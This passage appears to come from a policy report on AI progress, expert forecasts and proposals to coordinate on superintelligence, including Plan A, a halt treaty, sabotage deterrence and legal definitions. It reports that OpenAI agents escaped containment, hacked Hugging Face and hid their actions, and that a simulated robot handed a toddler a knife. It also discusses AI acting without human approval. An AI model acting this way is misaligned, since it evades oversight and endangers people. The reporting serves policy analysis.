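General-purpose language models can also control robots by writing code. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which each model practised ten household and industrial tasks with a simulated humanoid, then attempted each task in ten new scenes. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. It succeeded in all 30 attempts at playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart on a conveyor, but in only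 31 of 70 attempts at the other seven tasks. In 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models together got five dishes into the rack, and none of the models got any laundry into the washing machine.

The conveyor result is further from automating an industry than the Mercedes trial, because the robot was simulated. But it suggests that robots may do well in factories long before they are useful in homes, since a factory can keep its parts and layout the same from day to day.

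Tests on real robots show how much cost matters. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by Playground, a company that evaluates robot software, reports that the best language model finishes one in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading benchmark. A single attempt takes about three minutes and costs about $12 in computing. With nine failures for every success, each completed task takes about 30 minutes and costs about $115.

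If progress continued for a year at the pace since September, the best model would finish nine in ten of these tasks, compared with about a quarter at the slower pace of the past two years. But even a robot that hardly ever failed would cost about $240 an hour to run at today's price per attempt, not including the machine itself. Computing would also have to become much cheaper before such robots could compete with most workers.

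The recent pace may not last. Playground measures robot software by its odds of outscoring an older model, and the leader's odds have doubled about every five weeks since September, compared with every five months before. Two models released within eight days of each other produced most of that gain. Both control robots much better than their coding scores would predict, and Playground suspects that AI companies have started training models specifically to control robots. This training may have produced a one-time jump, or companies may have only just begun to look for improvements.

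For decades, people have expected useful household robots too soon. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) cites a Wall Street analyst who said in 1983 that the real market for personal robots was ten years away, and a South Korean minister who predicted in 2005 that every household in the country would have one by 2020. The paper also reports tests of five Claude models in six everyday situations. The models nearly always behaved well when they only had to describe what they would do, but often misunderstood their surroundings when they controlled a simulated robot. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. Bhamidipaty and colleagues designed the situations to provoke failures, so this rate is not an estimate of how often a real robot would do it. Employers and regulators will still want tests with actual robots, which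 take longer than tests with text.

Google lists unpredictable real conditions and the need for a lot of physical data as two further obstacles, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026). Simulation can supply some of that data. Skills can also spread quickly once a robot has learned them. The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* reports that Google's previous robot model could adapt to a new machine in a few hours. The pace would then depend on how quickly robots can be built.

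### Experiments take time

AI could also change the physical world by speeding up science. Baily and colleagues think generative AI helps researchers with observation, analysis, communication and organisation. Their indicators include patents, companies' earnings calls and the topics people ask AI about. These are better evidence that researchers use AI than that they discover more with it.

AI's help with research doesn't make cells grow faster or a battery wear out sooner in a test. Suppose a laboratory project takes twelve months, eight of them spent waiting for experiments. If AI did the other four months' work instantly, the project would still take eight months, so it would be only 1.5 times as fast. Mathematicians don't have to wait for experiments, which may partly explain why AI's most striking results so far are in mathematics.

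AI could save more time by choosing experiments better, so that scientists need fewer of them, or by running many at once. Robots could work through the night, and Google DeepMind's tests of Gemini Robotics 2.5 included transferring liquids with a pipette. But on Cotra's fast view of takeoff, physical technology advances by centuries in months. That would require a superintelligence to avoid most slow experiments, perhaps by simulating them accurately.

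### What experts forecast

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in June 2026, reports the latest results from a panel of AI experts and superforecasters. It defines AGI as commercially available AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Under this definition, the AI can cost up to five times as much as human labour, so it could qualify as AGI and still be too expensive to replace many workers.

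The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI existed. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, and experts gave a 25% chance that it would happen by 2039. Without that assumption, the experts' chance for 2039 is roughly 20%.

The panel also rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Electricity is at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. Experts on average gave a 35% chance of level 8 and another 35% chance of level 9 or 10. Since agriculture is one of Karnofsky's benchmarks, the estimate for levels 9 and 10 resembles a forecast of transformative AI.

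Experts therefore thought AI was more likely to rival agriculture in impact by 2040 than to outperform professionals in all desk work by about the same date. People who expect a gap of several years predict this order. The comparison is loose, though, because panellists may not have applied Karnofsky's demanding standard when they compared AI with agriculture. The AGI question also sets a late date, since a company could have the AI for some time before selling it or convincing most of the panel.

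Economists' forecasts of growth are much lower. Cowen expects AI to raise annual growth in the United States by half a percentage point. The optimists whom Baily and colleagues describe hope for a boom like that of the late 1990s, when computers and communications added about 1.5 points.

The panel answered between 20 April and 11 May 2026, before the autumn's results in mathematics and METR's assessment of Anthropic. The experts' median forecast was that by the end of the year AI would complete software tasks lasting 3.4 hours with 80% reliability. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR reported that Claude Mythos Preview could already complete tasks lasting just over three hours at that reliability.

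Todd found similar errors in many other forecasts. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months. The largest error was in mathematics. In December 2024 the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems around 2054, but OpenAI published an AI-generated proof of one of them in September 2026.

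Forecasters made much smaller errors about AI's effects outside the laboratory. They were off by less than two percentage points on the share of work tasks that AI assists with, and most correctly expected no large effect on output or employment by now. Todd's findings are a good reason to move the panel's date for AGI earlier, but a weaker reason to expect an earlier economic transformation. However, the economic forecasts were also easier to get right, because they predicted little change over 18 months.

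### Which view the evidence fits

All three views are consistent with AI earning high revenue while having little effect on economic output. If the gap lasts only months, AI companies can pay for the chips they need while other firms have barely begun to reorganise. If it lasts several years, AI would still earn a lot early on, before it can do everything. If change takes decades, firms can spend heavily on AI long before it makes them much more productive, as they did with computers.

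The robotics results are almost as ambiguous. Robots' current failures and costs are consistent with decades of gradual change, but also with superintelligence coming from software before robots matter much. A second year of progress at the recent pace would be hard to reconcile with a transition lasting several decades, at least in factories.

AI revenue has grown faster than *AI 2027* forecast, while ability has grown more slowly. This favours the view that weaker AI will transform the economy before top-expert-dominating AI arrives, but the transformation would also need enough time. If top-expert-dominating AI arrived in 2028, AI might be assisting with only about one work task in seven, and the economy would have had little time to change. If it arrived in the 2040s, as the panel's dates suggest, employers would have had two decades to put weaker AI to work.

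The small effects on profits and productivity fit the slowest view best, but they can't rule out the fastest, which doesn't depend on adoption outside AI companies. The speed of AI research is better evidence for choosing between those two views than economic statistics are.

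## How much time coordination proposals need

To coordinate on superintelligence, governments would have to recognise that it was close, negotiate terms and set up a way to detect violations. Suppose, using invented figures, that these steps take six, eighteen and twelve months, or 36 months in total. If superintelligence follows transformative AI by nine months, governments have to start 27 months before transformative AI arrives. If the gap is five years, they can start when transformative AI arrives and finish two years before superintelligence.

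### Two treaties as a check on the budget

In December 1961 the United Nations General Assembly called for a treaty to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The United States presented a draft in August 1965, countries began signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1968, and it came into force in March 1970. The process took 99 months, including 35 months of negotiation between the US draft and the first signatures. Countries without nuclear weapons then had up to two more years to bring their inspection agreements into force.

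The Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, was quicker. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in May 1985. Negotiations on the protocol began in December 1986 and took nine months. The protocol came into force in January 1989, 44 months after the report. But governments had a head start, because chemists had warned of the danger in 1974 and a more general ozone convention already existed.

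The table shows the latest date at which work could start, for gaps of different lengths.

| Gap between transformative AI and superintelligence | Invented budget (36 months) | Pace of the Montreal Protocol (44 months) | Pace of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (99 months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 27 months before transformative AI | 35 months before | 90 months before |
| 2 years | 12 months before | 20 months before | 75 months before |
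| 5 years | 24 months after | 16 months after | 39 months before |
| 20 years | 17 years after | 16 years after | 12 years after |

The invented budget is therefore optimistic, though not absurdly so. An AI agreement might need only two countries at first, which should make it quicker to negotiate. Verification would be harder than under the Montreal Protocol, which relies largely on countries reporting their own figures. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) estimates that the technology for monitoring AI data centres would take one to two years to get ready. If engineers did that work during the negotiations, the total would fall from 36 months to 24. If superintelligence followed transformative AI by nine months, the process would still have to start 15 months before transformative AI.

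For people who expect a gap of months, the date to start work on an agreement may already have passed. If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, as the AI Futures Project expects, the 36-month timeline means that work should have started at the end of 2024 for an agreement to take effect at the end of 2027.

### Plan A

The most detailed proposal is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario that Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and four colleagues published in July 2026. In the scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Larsen and his colleagues recommend this deal, which they call "Plan A", but do not expect it to happen.

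Under the deal, both governments would control the supply of new AI chips and track down existing ones. Astral Codex Ten, whose author contributed to the scenario, reports an estimate that the governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. The chips would go to data centres that both countries could inspect. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the scenario's authors, said in an August interview with Lawfare, a legal publication, that there would be two kinds of data centre. Those that serve customers would stay private, but slow connections between their chips would make them very inefficient for training new models. Research data centres would publish everything they did.

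Companies would then improve their AI gradually, under a limit that both countries raised together. By the mid-2030s AI would match the top human experts. Progress would pause there while these systems worked on alignment, the problem of making AI reliably pursue the goals people intend. Superintelligence would follow only when researchers were very confident they had solved alignment.

The trigger in the scenario is the 2028 presidential election, which AI dominates and whose winner carries out the policy he or she campaigned on. In *Plan A*, a list of questions for further research, Larsen (2026) says companies resume scaling up their AI in January 2030, or later if they cannot yet protect it from theft. Under the invented budget, work on verification must start in January 2027 for it to be working by January 2030.

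Plan A assumes a short gap between fully automated AI research and superintelligence. Kokotajlo guesses that it would last a few months to a year without a deal, so the deal has to come first. In August he already considered 2030 a late date for superintelligence. By November his project's forecasters thought top-expert-dominating AI might well arrive before 2028. If it did, a deal in 2029 would come after AI had passed the level at which Plan A is supposed to pause. Plan A favors governments adopting something like it soon, because the time remaining is unknown.

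A deal could also take too long. Astral Codex Ten argues that it should achieve its purpose within a decade or two, partly because treaties collapse. Russia suspended New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, in 2023, and it expired in 2026. The nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. If Plan A had a 5% chance of collapsing each year, it would have a 57% chance of surviving from 2029 to 2040. At 10% a year, its chance of surviving would be 31%.

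Cheating also limits how long an agreement could last. A country that hid 1.5% of the chips might need somewhat more than a decade to reach superintelligence with them. Better chips and algorithms would eventually let people train dangerous AI on equipment small enough to hide.

### Plans that need no agreement with China

The scenario compares Plan A with four alternatives, three of which require no deal. Under Plan D, American companies race ahead. Under Plan C, they slow down by a few months for safety while trying to stay ahead of China. Kokotajlo puts their lead at about six months, which limits how long they can slow down. Plan B adds measures to slow China down, from stricter export controls to cyberattacks or even military strikes.

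The United States could start all three plans without the 18 months of negotiation a treaty needs, so they suit a short gap better. But Plan D creates no extra time, and Plan C creates too little for a treaty, because adding the whole six-month lead to a nine-month gap gives only 15 months. Plan B might create more time, but it risks war.

In August Kokotajlo raised the chance he gave Plan A from 15% to 18% and cut the chance he gave Plan D from 30% to 20%. A petition from 1,000 employees of AI companies had encouraged him. It asked for governments to have the power to slow AI development and to coordinate the slowdown internationally. He said OpenAI and Anthropic had more or less endorsed the petition.

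### What happens if Plan A breaks down

Tom Davidson's main criticism, in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, is that a failed deal would make the gap much shorter. Plan A restrains software while companies keep building data centres, so total computing power would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. If the deal collapsed, a country could use all of it to improve AI as fast as possible.

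The speedup depends on how much faster AI research would go with ten times as much computing power. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that it would go about three times as fast. Davidson uses a factor of five and Larsen a factor of six. The table applies each figure to a gap between automated AI research and superintelligence that would otherwise last a year.

| Speed-up from ten times the computing power | Gap if the deal fails in 2033 | Gap if it fails in 2040 |
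|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 6 weeks | 4 to 5 days |
| 5 times | 2 weeks | 14 hours |
| 6 times | 10 days | 7 hours |

The figures for 2040 are probably too low, because they are based on the same speed-up for four tenfold increases in a row and don't account for Ord's point that developers must build each AI before it can design the next. But even six weeks would be far too little time to negotiate a new agreement.

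A country that broke the deal could also adopt years of forbidden improvements at once, because companies would publish their new algorithms, including the dangerous ones that the rules forbade anyone to use.

Davidson thinks how much this matters depends on what would happen without Plan A. If an intelligence explosion was already 99% likely to kill everyone, making it faster would hardly matter. But if a shortage of chips would have prevented an explosion, the deal could create a new danger.

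Plan A anticipates the problem and proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", which Kokotajlo describes as a fail-safe. Every new data centre would have kill switches that both the United States and China could use. In case somebody disabled the switches, the United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia and China would build its own in Canada, where the other side could easily seize them. Both countries would keep the chips they had when the deal began, so if the deal broke down, they would be roughly back where they started.

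Davidson doubts that this would work. A country would have to detect cheating and destroy the data centres within days, so a president who took a few days to decide might act too late. The country would probably have to destroy chip factories and robots too, since they could quickly replace what was lost. Davidson worries most about whether it would be willing to strike. Under nuclear deterrence, each side holds back because it fears retaliation, but Plan A requires a country to strike even though it will lose its own data centres as a result.

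The kill switches make the chips easier to destroy, but they do little to resolve this doubt about political will. Davidson suggests that highly reliable AI could destroy the chips without waiting for human approval. He also suggests limiting chips from the start and letting software improve slowly. Larsen is open to that version and thinks it might be easier to enforce.

Limiting chips has a drawback, because large models that reason in readable text are probably safer than small ones that reason in a form people cannot read. But limiting chips would leave a longer gap if the deal failed. It would also be easier to reverse, since governments could allow more chips later but would be very reluctant to destroy chips they had already paid for. Davidson leans towards starting with limits on chips, though he remains sympathetic to Plan A overall.

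### A treaty to halt development

The scenario's fourth alternative, Plan S, is to shut down the development of more advanced AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe, has drafted a treaty for such a shutdown. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would limit the number of arithmetic operations used in AI training and restrict dangerous research. People could keep using today's safe applications. The halt would last until development could continue without catastrophic risks.

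MIRI's *Summary* (2026) notes that the full report is more than fifty pages long, so some of the drafting is already done. The treaty would still need roughly the same negotiation and verification as Plan A. It would be simpler to run at first, because inspectors would not have to keep deciding which new systems were safe. Each government could order its own companies to stop on the day it signed, if it trusted the others until the inspectors were ready.

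A halt doesn't depend on the gap being any particular length, as long as it takes effect before the gap closes. The difficulty is that governments would first have to see the need for one. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related text, offers provisions that governments could use if they "recognized the dangers" of superintelligence. That recognition has no fixed date and could take much longer than the six months in the invented budget. Negotiations on the Montreal Protocol began twelve years after the first warnings about ozone.

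According to Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, MIRI's Nate Soares doubts that Plan A would work as written but thinks it might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to switch to a halt. Plan A raises the concern that a halt would not last. If either deal collapsed after five years, Plan A would have produced more safety research with the help of better AI, while a halt that also stopped chip production would have left far less computing power for a race. Which matters more depends on how useful AI is for safety research, and nobody has yet tested that with AI as able as the top human experts.

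### Threatened sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes a form of deterrence. If one state tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, perhaps first by interfering with training runs and in the extreme case by bombing data centres. Fear of sabotage should discourage any state from trying. The paper calls this "mutual assured AI malfunction", by analogy with the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

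A state would sabotage a rival's project if it had intelligence reports that the rival was close to a decisive lead. Sabotage needs no treaty, so it can work much faster than Plan A. Suppose the state takes three months to discover the project and one more to decide and attack. The attack would come in time if the gap between automated research and superintelligence lasted nine months, but not if it lasted three.

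Detecting a rival's progress may be the hard part. Companies can improve AI software inside existing data centres, so satellite images might show nothing unusual while AI advanced very quickly. A state that could not tell how far its rival had got might attack too late, or attack a harmless project. Inspections would make such mistakes less likely, but governments would have to negotiate them first.

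Sabotage also does not end the danger, because a company that had copied its models elsewhere could resume work when it found more chips. At best, an attack would give people more time to negotiate an agreement.

### Commitments that take effect at a stated capability

Governments or companies could negotiate rules now that would take effect only when AI reached a stated level. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing on a "trigger point" that marks the start of an intelligence explosion, such as when AI automates half of machine-learning researchers' work. Without one, people may never agree that something serious has begun if AI improves in modest steps. An agreed trigger would reduce the six months for recognition to the time it takes to measure AI's abilities.

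Measuring them also takes time. METR took eleven weeks to assess Anthropic, more than a quarter of a nine-month gap. Inspectors would need continuous access to a company's data to announce promptly that a trigger had been met.

The trigger must also come early enough. If the share of Anthropic's AI research that Claude "led" kept rising at its February–August 2026 pace, it would reach half in about February 2027. Leading research is not the same as automating it, so reaching half would not necessarily meet MacAskill and Moorhouse's condition. But the trend suggests that a trigger that sounds distant may be only months away.

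If the trigger only started negotiations, governments would still need 30 months for the remaining steps in the invented budget. This kind of commitment suits a short gap only if governments have negotiated the terms and set up verification in advance. The trigger should also be based on what AI can do, since a surge in economic growth might come too late.

### Sharing the gains

Some agreements are only possible while nobody knows who will reach superintelligence first. MacAskill and Moorhouse propose that the United States and China each promise to respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits if it gets there first. They argue that a country should prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of controlling everything.

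A simple model shows why the chance to make such a deal would disappear. Suppose each country values a share s of the world's resources at √s, so that the first few per cent matter much more than the last few. A country with a probability p of winning everything should then accept any guaranteed share for which

√s > p

or s > p². If each country has a 50% chance of winning, each will accept anything above 25%, which leaves half of the total to bargain over. If one country has a 90% chance, it will want at least 81% and the other will accept as little as 1%, which leaves 18%. Once somebody has won, the winner has no reason to accept less than everything.

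Countries have to sign this deal before one of them has a clear lead, however long the gap turns out to be. A gap of ten years would not help if everyone could see in the first year who was going to win. The invented budget allows about 24 months, which covers only signing the deal because the sharing would start later. Enforcement is the harder problem, because the winner might be powerful enough to break its promise. If superintelligence made everyone much richer, though, the winner would give up less of what it cared about by keeping its promise.

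Companies could make similar promises. In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed that AI companies commit to giving away part of any profits above an agreed share of world output. If the threshold were 1%, a company would have to earn about $1 trillion a year in profit before it paid anything. Such a clause might not take effect until after superintelligence arrives, so it would distribute the gains without providing more time.

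From the start, Plan A would give countries that joined the deal access to AI and part of the wealth it created. Americans would receive a yearly dividend, beginning at $25,000 per person in 2033. According to Astral Codex Ten, the dividend would reach $1.6 million in 2035, which would require economic growth far beyond anything in history.

### Pacing makes the gap partly a choice

Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast the most capable systems improve, without stopping progress entirely. It could make the gap between transformative AI and superintelligence much longer than in the usual forecasts, which assume no such limits.

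Larsen's best guess is that cutting the computing power available for AI research by 90% would make an intelligence explosion six times slower. A nine-month gap would become 54 months, 18 months longer than the 36-month budget. But his estimates range from 3.5 to 8 times. At the low end, the gap would last about 31 months, and governments would miss the deadline by nearly five months.

A government that could make such a cut quickly could slow its own companies first and negotiate afterwards, so it would not have to finish a treaty before the gap began. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that he regrets leaving serious domestic regulation out of the early years of the scenario. He now thinks the United States would be more likely to get a deal with China if it had already adopted a good version of the rules at home, and that domestic rules might be easier to pass.

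If the United States had a six-month lead in AI and slowed down alone for several years, it should expect China to overtake it. A domestic slowdown would therefore allow time for negotiation only if China slowed down too or the talks moved quickly.

Pacing could also ensure that AI transforms the economy before superintelligence arrives. In Plan A, AI matches the top professionals in nearly every field by 2035, at much lower cost, and governments have to limit economic growth to one doubling a year. By any measure of its effects, AI would be transformative about five years before superintelligence. People would live through an enormous upheaval in those years, but they would have time to respond before superintelligence brought another.

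### What can wait until AI can help

Governments do not have to solve every problem in advance, since AI may be able to help with some of them. One could argue that they should work only on alignment now, because an aligned superintelligence can help solve everything else, and nothing else will matter if superintelligence is misaligned. MacAskill and Moorhouse partly agree. They see little value in preparing for nanotechnology now, because it will probably come late in a period of rapid progress, when much better AI will be available.

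Other problems will arise before AI is good enough to solve them. A small group could use AI of intermediate ability to seize control of a country. The group would then also control any superintelligence developed later, so nobody else could use it to restore the balance of power. AI might also disrupt public debate before it could help manage the disruption.

Some problems arise late but can only be solved early. Sharing the gains from AI is one example. Rules for autonomous weapons are another, because the norms governments set now could affect how many drones they build later. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect major new agreements on outer space by about 2027. The last major one has lasted nearly sixty years, so a new one could still be in force when robots can mine asteroids.

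Treaties take years to negotiate, politicians hold office for fixed terms, and people need time to learn. Superintelligence would not necessarily shorten these institutional delays much, but AI could reduce parts of the hypothetical budget. For example, two countries could let AI delegates exchange secrets during a negotiation, report only the agreed terms and then delete the rest. If AI cut recognition to two months and halved the time for negotiation, but inspectors still needed a year, the total would be 23 months. That would just fit within a two-year gap, but not a nine-month one.

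Governments can sometimes postpone a problem. For example, they could agree that nobody may send probes to settle other star systems for now, which would give them time to work out fair rules with AI's help. They could also get that help sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that American and British civil servants working on sensitive matters cannot easily use the best AI models. Changing procurement rules and training staff now could give them access earlier, and even a few months could matter a great deal if the time between transformative AI and superintelligence is short.

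### Planning for a broad range of dates

Toby Ord argues in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* that people should plan for both early and late arrival of transformative AI instead of choosing between them. He loosely defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median date is 2038, and his 80% range is three to 100 years away.

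He gives two reasons for such a wide range. Well-informed experts disagree, and it would be overconfident to assume that most of them are wrong. Many experts are also very uncertain themselves. Kokotajlo's forecast from early 2026 gave a 28% chance that AI would match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks during the current presidential term, 35% for the next term, 13% for the one after and 24% for later. Planning only for the most likely term would mean being unprepared almost two times out of three.

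Forecasts have moved earlier since then, and METR's assessment is a good reason to move Ord's earlier too. His advice does not depend on the exact dates. He warns officials against picking whichever plausible date suits them, like a mayor who ignores a volcano because experts give it only a 20% chance of erupting next year. He also warns them against waiting for certainty, because by then they will probably only be able to react.

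The same reasoning applies to the gap. Suppose transformative AI is equally likely to arrive in January 2028, 2032 or 2040, and the gap is equally likely to last nine months, two years or five years whichever date is right. That gives nine possible futures. If governments start the 36-month programme in January 2027, they finish by the time superintelligence arrives in eight of them, compared with only three if they wait for transformative AI before starting.

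Ord recommends that governments and universities hedge by giving early dates more attention than their probability alone would justify, because the world is least prepared for them. But he thinks people who already work on AI risk may be betting too heavily on early dates. A book takes about five years to have much effect, and he puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at only about one in five. Founding a research field or training students can also be worthwhile, even if it takes years to pay off.

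Late dates also call for different preparations. By 2035 the United States will have a different president, other companies may lead in AI, and China may have overtaken the West in chips. Plans that depend on today's leaders could be worthless by then, but a reliable way to check what a data centre is doing would still be useful to whichever governments had to make the deal.

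## How definitions and dates work in law and public commitments

If a law imposes a duty once AI becomes transformative, someone has to decide when that has happened. Officials can apply a test based on AI's effects, like Karnofsky's rough definition, only after those effects appear. In the invented timeline from earlier, a duty tied to economic growth would take effect four years too late to restrain anyone building a superintelligence. Officials can test for abilities earlier, even before a system is released, but they need a list of which abilities count, and that list may cover harmless systems, miss dangerous ones, or both.

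### A ban based on what AI could do

On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill would make the ban permanent and punish some violations with up to 20 years in prison. It has not become law, and Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considers it unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. A bill in the United Kingdom has the same aim, according to Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*.

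The definition changed while the sponsors were drafting the bill. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an early summary by Sanders and Casar, covered AI that could "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks". The bill as introduced covers AI that beats human performance in most domains or tasks, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026).

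Both versions set a lower bar than Bostrom's definition, which requires AI to greatly exceed humans in virtually all domains. In the invented timeline, AI could beat humans at most tasks a year or more before it became superintelligent. A ban needs some margin like this because it has to stop a company before it has the forbidden system. But the bill would then forbid more than its title suggests.

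The bill's definition also includes any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Nobody can safely test for that directly, so inspectors would have to infer it from lesser abilities. The bill lists six that "could lead to" superintelligence and calls them "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) mentions a system's ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions.

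The first trait on the list is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the bill would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any of the six traits. The sponsors said in their press release that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get round restrictions to hack into computers. By that description, the bill would outlaw the leading companies' existing systems. People could face criminal penalties for reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

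Casar has answered only part of this objection. He told reporters in September that the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he hoped for medical breakthroughs. The bill's separate, temporary pause covers only systems trained with at least 10^25 arithmetic operations, but that limit does not help a company whose existing model has a forbidden trait. Sanders may not see this as a flaw. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that his announcement cited an incident in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise, hacked the company Hugging Face and tried to hide what they were doing.

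A more exact trigger would be hard to write. If the bill had said that AI must not make research progress more than twice as fast, instead of using "greatly accelerate", METR's evaluators could not have told a court whether Anthropic had broken the rule. METR thought the company's speed-up from all causes could plausibly be as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times.

In November Casar proposed a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement alone. He would still have to define the term. Reason notes that the September bill uses the term once without defining it, and that Casar pointed to that bill when an interviewer asked how a narrower ban would work.

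The AI researcher Gary Marcus objects more to the ban's permanence than to its wording. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), he accepts that a temporary pause, perhaps for several years, may be necessary, and he wants a federal AI agency. But he thinks a permanent ban by one country goes too far.

A broad definition does less damage when the law imposes lighter duties. Senator Josh Hawley's bill of September 2025, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, would set up a federal programme to evaluate advanced AI. According to a summary by CongressDocket, it applies to systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its definition of superintelligence includes long-term autonomous operation as well as superhuman cognitive performance. If the threshold covered a harmless system, the developer would lose time and money on tests, whereas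 a similar mistake under the Sanders–Casar bill could send somebody to prison.

### When a prohibition would end

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, is a public appeal with no legal force. It describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", which is close to Bostrom's definition. It calls for a prohibition on developing such AI until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". A draft bill on data centres quotes this wording (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026).

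The prohibition could begin at once, so nobody would have to recognise transformative AI first. Deciding when to lift it would be harder, because the Statement does not specify how many scientists make a consensus or how to measure public support. Governments would have to settle both questions before turning the appeal into law. Otherwise, companies and their critics could dispute whether the conditions had been met or ever would be.

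A 2023 open letter, quoted in the same draft bill, called for a pause of at least six months on training systems "more powerful than GPT-4". Naming a model makes the threshold easy to understand but not easy to apply. A new model might be better than GPT-4 at mathematics and worse at writing, and the letter gave no method for weighing the two.

The pause in the Sanders–Casar bill would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. These conditions are easier to check than a scientific consensus, but Congress could prolong the pause by refusing to fund the department, which might then never be fully staffed.

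### The European Union's computing threshold

Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, officials presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model crossing that threshold, or of learning that it will. It must also test the model, reduce any risks that could affect society widely, and report serious incidents.

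The threshold only creates a presumption. A developer can argue that its model is less capable than presumed, and the Commission can designate a smaller model that it considers just as capable. The Commission can also change the threshold without a new law.

It needs that power because the amount of computation needed for a given ability keeps changing. Suppose it halves every year. A model that takes 10^26 operations to train in 2026 would take about 6 × 10^24 in 2030, and a company could train it without crossing the threshold. If training efficiency instead improved as fast as software does in the earlier example with r = 1.25, the same reduction would take about 13 months.

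For now, the threshold is too low to indicate much about how close AI is to superintelligence. Outside estimates suggest that GPT-4, which OpenAI finished training in 2022, had crossed it well before European negotiators agreed on the number. The threshold is more useful for choosing which companies regulators should watch.

### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

For several years, a contract between Microsoft and OpenAI made a great deal of money depend on whether AGI had arrived. Microsoft invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and received a licence to its technology that excluded AGI. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and its board had the right to decide when the company had achieved it. OpenAI could therefore gain by declaring AGI early, while Microsoft would want a later declaration.

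The companies tried to make the test more objective. In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that they had agreed in 2023 to define AGI as systems that could generate about $100 billion in profit. The definition depended on a system's ability to generate the profit, so OpenAI did not have to earn the money first. The companies could still have disagreed about how much profit a system would eventually make.

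In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified that AGI had been reached. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, even after AGI. A panel removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but its members would still have had to interpret the vague phrase "most economically valuable work".

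The companies dropped the milestone six months later. Under the agreement they announced in April 2026, OpenAI will pay Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a fixed total, regardless of how its technology progresses or whether anyone thinks it has built AGI. Microsoft's licence still runs until 2032 but is no longer exclusive. Legislators who plan to rely on a definition should be worried that two companies with expert staff and skilled lawyers found dates more workable.

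### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed on 29 September 2026, also sets deadlines. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

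Anyone will be able to check whether a company has hired an auditor by 31 December. But the commitments are voluntary, and their deadlines will stay the same even if AI improves faster than the signatories expected.

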